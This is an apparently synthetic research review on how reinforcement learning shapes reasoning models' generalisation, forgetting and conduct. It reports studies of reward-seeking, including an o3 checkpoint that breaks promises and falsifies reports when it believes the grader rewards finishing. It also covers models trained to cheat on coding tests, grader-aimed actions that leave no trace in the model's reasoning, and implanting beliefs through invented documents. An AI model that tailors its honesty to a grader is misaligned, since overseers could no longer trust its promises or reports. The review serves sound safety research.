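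These findings may conflict less than they seem to. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL raised pass@128 only when pre-training had covered the task lightly and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pre-training often covers mathematics and coding too heavily for ordinary benchmarks in those subjects to meet the first condition. Most of the negative results also come from fairly small models and limited training, so they don't establish a limit on what RL can add in larger models. Yang acknowledges that a much larger scale may matter.

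### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone and tested them on other subjects. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for correct answers. The other two learned by SFT on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, one from its thinking mode and one from its non-thinking mode.

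Each average in the table covers four benchmarks and was recomputed from the individual scores, because the paper's averages for "other reasoning" contain errors. "Other reasoning" covers science, code, planning and medicine. "General tasks" covers answering questions about a conversation, applying common sense about time, following instructions and spotting false statements.

| Average score | Mathematics | Other reasoning | General tasks |
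|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| SFT, thinking examples | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| SFT, non-thinking examples | 32.2% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| RL | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

RL improved all three averages, while SFT substantially lowered scores on general tasks. SFT's gain on other reasoning tasks comes almost entirely from the planning benchmark, where the starting model scored 10.7% and all three trained models scored above 65%. Without that benchmark, both SFT models are within a point of the starting model's 36.6%, and the RL model reaches 46.2%.

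The damage from SFT may be partly superficial. Both SFT models scored 2% to 3% on the benchmark of false statements, where guessing yes or no should give about 50%. The models were probably failing to answer in the expected form, which is a real fault but not the same as losing knowledge. The starting model had only been pre-trained, so RL may likewise have improved some scores by teaching it to answer questions properly.

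Of the two SFT models, the one trained on thinking examples gained much more in mathematics but lost more on general tasks, mostly because of the benchmark about time. This comparison is limited because the non-thinking examples may also have contained some reasoning, as Qwen3's visible answers often do. No RL model answered directly, so RL's better retention can't be credited to thinking.

Huan and colleagues compare models using a transferability index, which divides the average relative change in another area by the average relative change in mathematics. For general tasks, the index is −41% for the SFT model trained with thinking examples and −250% for the one trained without them. The second model lost less of its general ability, but its index is lower because dividing by its small improvement in mathematics magnifies the loss.

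*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) reports less encouraging results for RL. It compared 18 released RL models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the areas they had trained on and lost 3.2 elsewhere. Twelve of the 18 did worse elsewhere, but the average loss comes from three very large drops. Without those three models, the average change elsewhere is a gain of about 1.3 points.

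Released models differ in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran RL on three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from one area, either mathematics, code or knowledge-based subjects. Training on mathematics also improved coding but lowered scores on questions about medicine, law and finance. No copy made a statistically significant overall gain outside its training area.

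The copy trained on knowledge-based subjects became worse at those subjects and better at mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest that it improved at mathematics because loosely structured reasoning includes the more formal kind needed there. Yang's results point to another possible explanation. The starting model tends to write at length, and training under a limit of about 8,000 tokens could have taught it to finish more of its mathematics answers.

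Huan and colleagues started with a model that had only been pre-trained, whereas Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow instructions. RL could therefore improve the first model's answers in almost any subject simply by making it better at answering questions. Model size may also matter. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues trained models on questions about cause and probability. RL generalised better than SFT only for some combinations of model size and type of training question, and the model had to be reasonably good at such questions before RL began.

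### Harder tasks and new environments

Agents show a similar contrast between near and distant tasks. Xi and colleagues sorted the tasks in five text environments into easy and hard by how often a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved them before training. RL on only the easy shopping tasks in WebShop raised that model's success on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% it reached by training on hard tasks. The order of training could matter too. In TextCraft, a game about crafting items, the model solved 64.0% of hard tasks when it trained on easy tasks first and 57.0% when it trained on hard ones first.

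The seven-billion-parameter agents gained 41.5 points on average in their training environments but only 3.4 in the others. In SearchQA, which appears in the table below, agents answer questions using a search engine.

| Trained in | Change there, points | Average change elsewhere | Largest loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | −2.4 (ALFWorld) |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | −9.8 (ALFWorld) |
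| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | None |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 (SearchQA) |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 (WebShop) |

Some individual effects were large, which the averages don't show. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points. In the researchers' example, the untrained agent pasted the whole request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every turn, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent came to depend on the list. If so, the agent's reasoning didn't prevent it from learning a habit that failed in WebShop.

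The researchers also trained agents in one environment after another. An agent that learned WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5% in TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained only there, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%. Over a sequence of five environments, the agents forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA, but their final scores were similar to those of an agent trained on all five at once. All of these agents reasoned before acting. Many of Liu and colleagues' agents did too, but they lost much of their earlier ability after training in a single text world, so something other than reasoning must explain the much better retention here.

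### Why RL tends to forget less than SFT

One explanation is that RL usually changes the model less than SFT does. RL reinforces responses the model was already fairly likely to produce, whereas SFT may have to make very unlikely tokens likely.

Researchers often measure such changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart:

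KL = sum over responses of [new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)]

Suppose the starting model solves a problem by method A in 30% of its responses and by method B in 1%, and is wrong in the rest. There are several ways to train it to be right every time.

| After training | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|
| Uses A and B in the original ratio of 30 to 1 | ln(1 / 0.31) = 1.17 |
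| Always uses A | ln(1 / 0.30) = 1.20 |
| Always uses B | ln(1 / 0.01) = 4.61 |

The first row is the smallest change that makes the model always right. RL can end up near the first or second row, because it mostly reinforces right answers that the model already gives. SFT leads to the third row if all its examples use method B. Both the RL and SFT models solve the problem, but SFT has changed the model far more. The account depends on the assumption that this larger change also disturbs the model's behaviour on other tasks.

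The example also suggests how a model trained with RL can forget little and still lose rare solutions. Dropping method B entirely increases the KL divergence by only 0.03. An explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model may therefore do little to preserve such solutions. When Yue and colleagues added one, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower.

Huan and colleagues found that their RL model did have a much lower KL divergence from the starting model than their SFT models. The changes inside the network fit the explanation less well. On general tasks, the average activations moved by 36.9 units in the RL model, 38.2 in the SFT model trained on thinking examples and 113.7 in the SFT model trained on non-thinking examples. The RL model and the thinking SFT model moved almost equally far, but RL raised the general score by about 8 points and SFT lowered it by about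 25. The non-thinking SFT model moved much further than the thinking one, but its score fell less. The direction of a change may therefore matter as well as its size.

Staying close to the starting model also has a drawback if that model lacks a useful method. Yue and colleagues found that SFT on reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised a model's scores at every number of attempts they tested, whereas RL raised them only when the model had few attempts. SFT can teach the model methods it would rarely or never have tried, so it may be the better choice even if it causes more forgetting.

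The KL account suggests how thinking itself could reduce forgetting. The smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that makes a model always right is ln(1 / *p*), where *p* is its chance of being right before training. If the model is right 10% of the time when it answers directly and 50% of the time when it thinks, the minimum falls from 2.30 to 0.69. Testing this would require training copies of one model by RL with and without thinking, then measuring the KL divergence and forgetting in each. Yue, Yang, Krishnamurthy, Hu, Xi and their colleagues had every model reason, and Huan and colleagues varied thinking only in the SFT examples, so none of them made that comparison.

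## Learned behaviour that depends on cues about the task or the grader

So far, "robust" has meant that a model still gives right answers when its environment changes. But RL also shapes conduct, such as whether a model attempts a question, keeps a promise or admits failure, and conduct can change with the environment even when the model's skill doesn't. In one deliberately constructed example, RL on a set of questions made a model stop answering the same questions when they had a different label. In another experiment, a model from an OpenAI training run kept or broke promises depending on what it believed its grader rewarded. However, OpenAI also found that honesty and caution taught in one field carried over to many others. None of these studies compares thinking with direct answering, so they suggest how reasoning might affect conduct but don't measure the effect.

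### Two labels for the same questions

In one experiment, researchers put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice questions, using the same questions with both labels. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports this example, and Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. A "model organism" here is a model that researchers give a known fault to study it.

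The experiment first used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to respond as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Every response begins with the character's name, so each character's responses are easy to count. After SFT on equal numbers of examples of the two characters, the model responded as each about half the time.

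The RL stage used only questions with label A and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Under label B it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always responded as Alice. RL on label B had the opposite effect.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a mixture of fixed ways of behaving, which they call policies. If *w* is the weight of each character,

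P(response) = *w*(Alice) × P(response from Alice) + *w*(Bob) × P(response from Bob)

RL can raise the reward just by changing the weights. In the researchers' simplified version, each character has an adjustable number η, and its weight is e^η divided by the sum of e^η over all the characters. Training then changes each η at the rate

*w* × (character's average reward − average reward of the whole mixture)

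Suppose each character is right 60% of the time when it answers. Under label A, Alice's average reward is 0.6 and Bob's is 0, so an even mixture averages 0.3. The rate is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = +0.15 for Alice and 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.15 for Bob. The table shows these changes in steps of size 1.

| Invented example, RL on label A | Weight of Alice | Accuracy, label A | Accuracy, label B |
|---|---|---|---|
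| Start | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| After 1 step | 57% | 34% | 26% |
| After 10 steps | 89% | 54% | 6% |
| In the limit | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The real model also went from 30% to 60% under label A in preliminary tests that sampled its tokens at random. The 40% reported above comes from always taking the most likely token, which exaggerates small imbalances in the mixture. In the invented example, neither character learns or forgets anything, so the zero under label B does not measure what the model knows.

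The researchers deliberately produced this failure by teaching the model to refuse, and they describe the setup as artificial. The result shows that a model can learn a skill in training and still not show it elsewhere, but it does not show that this is common. The label is a cue, like the shortcuts in some collections of belief stories, and nothing in training discourages the model from relying on it.

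If we add a third character, Carol, who answers under both labels, she earns exactly as much as Alice during RL on label A, so the reward doesn't favour her more general behaviour. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that when two policies in the simplified model earn the same top reward, the one that starts out more common keeps growing relative to the other. Carol's weight would therefore shrink relative to Alice's if it started out smaller. Training on both labels would favour Carol, since Alice would earn nothing on half of the questions.

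Variety in training helps only if it covers the cue that matters and the model has a general policy that RL can select. In a larger version with six labels, the researchers taught the model 20 policies, each answering under a different set of three labels. RL on three of the labels raised accuracy on those three to about 60% and lowered it to zero on the others. No policy answered under all six, so RL selected the one that matched its training labels.

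The cue can also be the question collection itself rather than an artificial tag. When the researchers replaced the two labels with two different question collections, RL on either one again reduced accuracy on the other to zero. They also labelled questions with years, to imitate a developer who keeps retraining a model on recent tasks. RL on questions marked 2025 and then on questions marked 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

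### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Models can also respond to cues about what a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicates that a "grader" rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders usually reward what developers want, so a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike.

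Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough to catch every action aimed at the grader. In tests of two saved copies of the model from the training run, 30% to 32% of transcripts contained explicit reasoning about the grader, but 39% to 42% ended in an action aimed at it, so at least some of those actions came without any stated reasoning about it.

The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs and measured the effect on its behaviour. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that described what the grader and another party preferred. Stating these preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved them or realised it was being tested. The documents never showed an AI model acting on the preferences, so the model couldn't copy that behaviour from them.

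Each measurement needs two copies of the model. For one, the documents say that the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. For the second copy, the preferences are swapped. For a style *f*,

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the leadership prefers it

This contrast is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may infer that users want the same thing, so following the grader's preference could be an attempt to help users.

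The team applied the method to checkpoints from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool it needs to finish its task.

| How often the model broke its promise | Early in RL | Late in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
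| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late copy had broken promises about as often before it read the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to. The documents made the early copy more honest in both conditions, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The late copy became much more honest only when it read that the grader rewarded honesty. In a second test, which tempts the model to falsify a report, the gap between the two conditions was also small early in training and large late in training.

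Højmark and colleagues also measured three harmless choices of coding style on 14 tests, using four saved copies. The average gap in favour of the grader grew during RL, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later copies just absorb documents better, because that should have widened all the gaps. The increase in the grader's gap was clear on short programming tasks and on the promise test, but uneven on two of the other main tests.

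A further check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by RL to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose less, from 2 points to 15.

The researchers conclude that RL can make models more reward-seeking, and that these models may then stop behaving well when the grader changes or nobody is grading. They acknowledge that their evidence about RL comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning on false documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

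### A negative result on Olmo 3

A replication attempt in December 2026 didn't find the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a researcher writing as vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its RL with automatically checked rewards.

Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. RL strengthens reasoning about the grader only if that reasoning earns more reward than doing the task, which depends on the tasks, the grader and what the model already tends to do. EleutherAI, an open research group, had similar trouble producing a related behaviour, cheating to get a higher score. It reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that none of the RL runs it could feasibly study produced high rates of cheating.

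The measurement could also have missed the effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and fine-tuning method extensively, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. A model that can state an implanted fact when asked directly may still not recall it during a task. The gap was small for Kimi K2.5 even though it had been trained to cheat, which suggests that the method's sensitivity may vary between models. A good check is to train a copy of the model to please its grader and see whether the method detects it, as the original team did with gpt-oss-120b.

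The results from one run of o3 and from Olmo 3 can both be right, because RL may increase reward-seeking in some training runs but not others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and this could help explain such differences.

### Good conduct that spreads

If a narrow reward can encourage bad conduct in other settings, it might encourage good conduct too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They generated realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and wrote criteria for scoring replies to each conversation. In one example, a user wants a cosmetic firmware update for hundreds of warehouse robots in under an hour, and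 a good reply recommends a safer alternative.

One model's RL data was 5% these conversations and the rest ordinary RL data. A comparison model received the same amount of RL on ordinary data alone. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety, honesty and usefulness in health care, and 30 of those gains were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on three tests. The average gain was 9.1 points.

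A stricter experiment used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model still improved on 17 of 19 tests, including several that had little to do with health.

| Score, higher is better | Ordinary RL | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in its reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
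| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could be due to chance, but the other three were statistically significant. The reward seems to have mattered more than the subject of the conversations. When the researchers kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, scores didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. When they rewarded the beneficial traits, scores improved on seven of the ten.

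The trait-trained model also kept more of its good conduct when prompted to give bad medical advice. It kept about 74% of its average score on five health tests, which fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, while the comparison model kept 36%, falling from 0.395 to 0.144. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful advice, so the trait-trained model had not become less responsive to prompts in general.

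Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice. The trait-trained model's scores fell much less on tests outside health, but the comparison model here had received no RL, so they note that any large amount of RL might have protected it similarly.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, used open models and data to reproduce the core results on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b. They trained it for 100 steps of GRPO with 512 attempts per step. The model improved in fields left out of training and on general alignment tests, and became more resistant to harmful prompts.

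The effects were much weaker on the other models they tried, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to improve these models, and that newer models have less room for improvement. GRPO can do little to improve a model that already meets nearly all the criteria. The replication therefore supports the claim that trained traits can spread, but not the claim that 5% of such data would have a large effect on every model.

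### A principle, or a guess about the grader

Reasoning could help a model apply a principle in an unfamiliar setting. A model rewarded for admitting that it can't verify a medical study might reason, in a programming task, that it shouldn't report success without checking. That would explain the spread from health to coding, but training could also have made the network more honest in general, without any written reasoning. Jagadeesh and colleagues mainly discuss shared traits and personas, and their scores don't show what part reasoning played.

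Reasoning could equally help a model work out what a new grader rewards. The evidence for this is more direct, though it comes only from hand-picked transcripts. In one, the late copy of o3 recalls that the leadership considers any broken commitment a failure. It then reasons that the grader will only run the tests, makes the promise and plans to break it. This model is adaptable in the sense that it can change its behaviour to suit a new reward. That would help in a card game with a new scoring rule, but it also means that the model's promises can't be relied on.

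High scores on honesty tests don't show whether a model follows a principle or recognises the test, because either may lead to the same answers. The reduction in cheating on impossible coding tasks is somewhat better evidence for a principle, since the model gave up an apparent chance to pass. But Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models side with the developers because they identify a stated grader preference as a trap. A more informative test would apply their method to a trait-trained model. If the model stayed honest when it believed that the grader rewarded dishonesty, its honesty would probably not depend on pleasing the grader. Repeating the test with thinking on and off could show whether written reasoning strengthens or weakens that honesty.

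Only a few existing experiments come close to comparing dependence on cues with and without reasoning. In the main experiment with Alice and Bob, the model gave a name and an answer without reasoning first, so dependence on a cue doesn't require reasoning. Barzdukas and colleagues also taught a version in which one policy reasoned in English and answered only under label A, while the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only under label B. After RL on label B, the model usually refused under label A even though it reasoned first. But the researchers had taught it reasoning that led to refusal, and they varied the language of the reasoning, not whether the model reasoned.

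OpenAI's trait study scores both GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Instant, but as part of a survey of released models, not a controlled comparison of the two modes. Samyani and Jozdien trained GPT-OSS-20B at a medium reasoning setting and had no version that answered directly.
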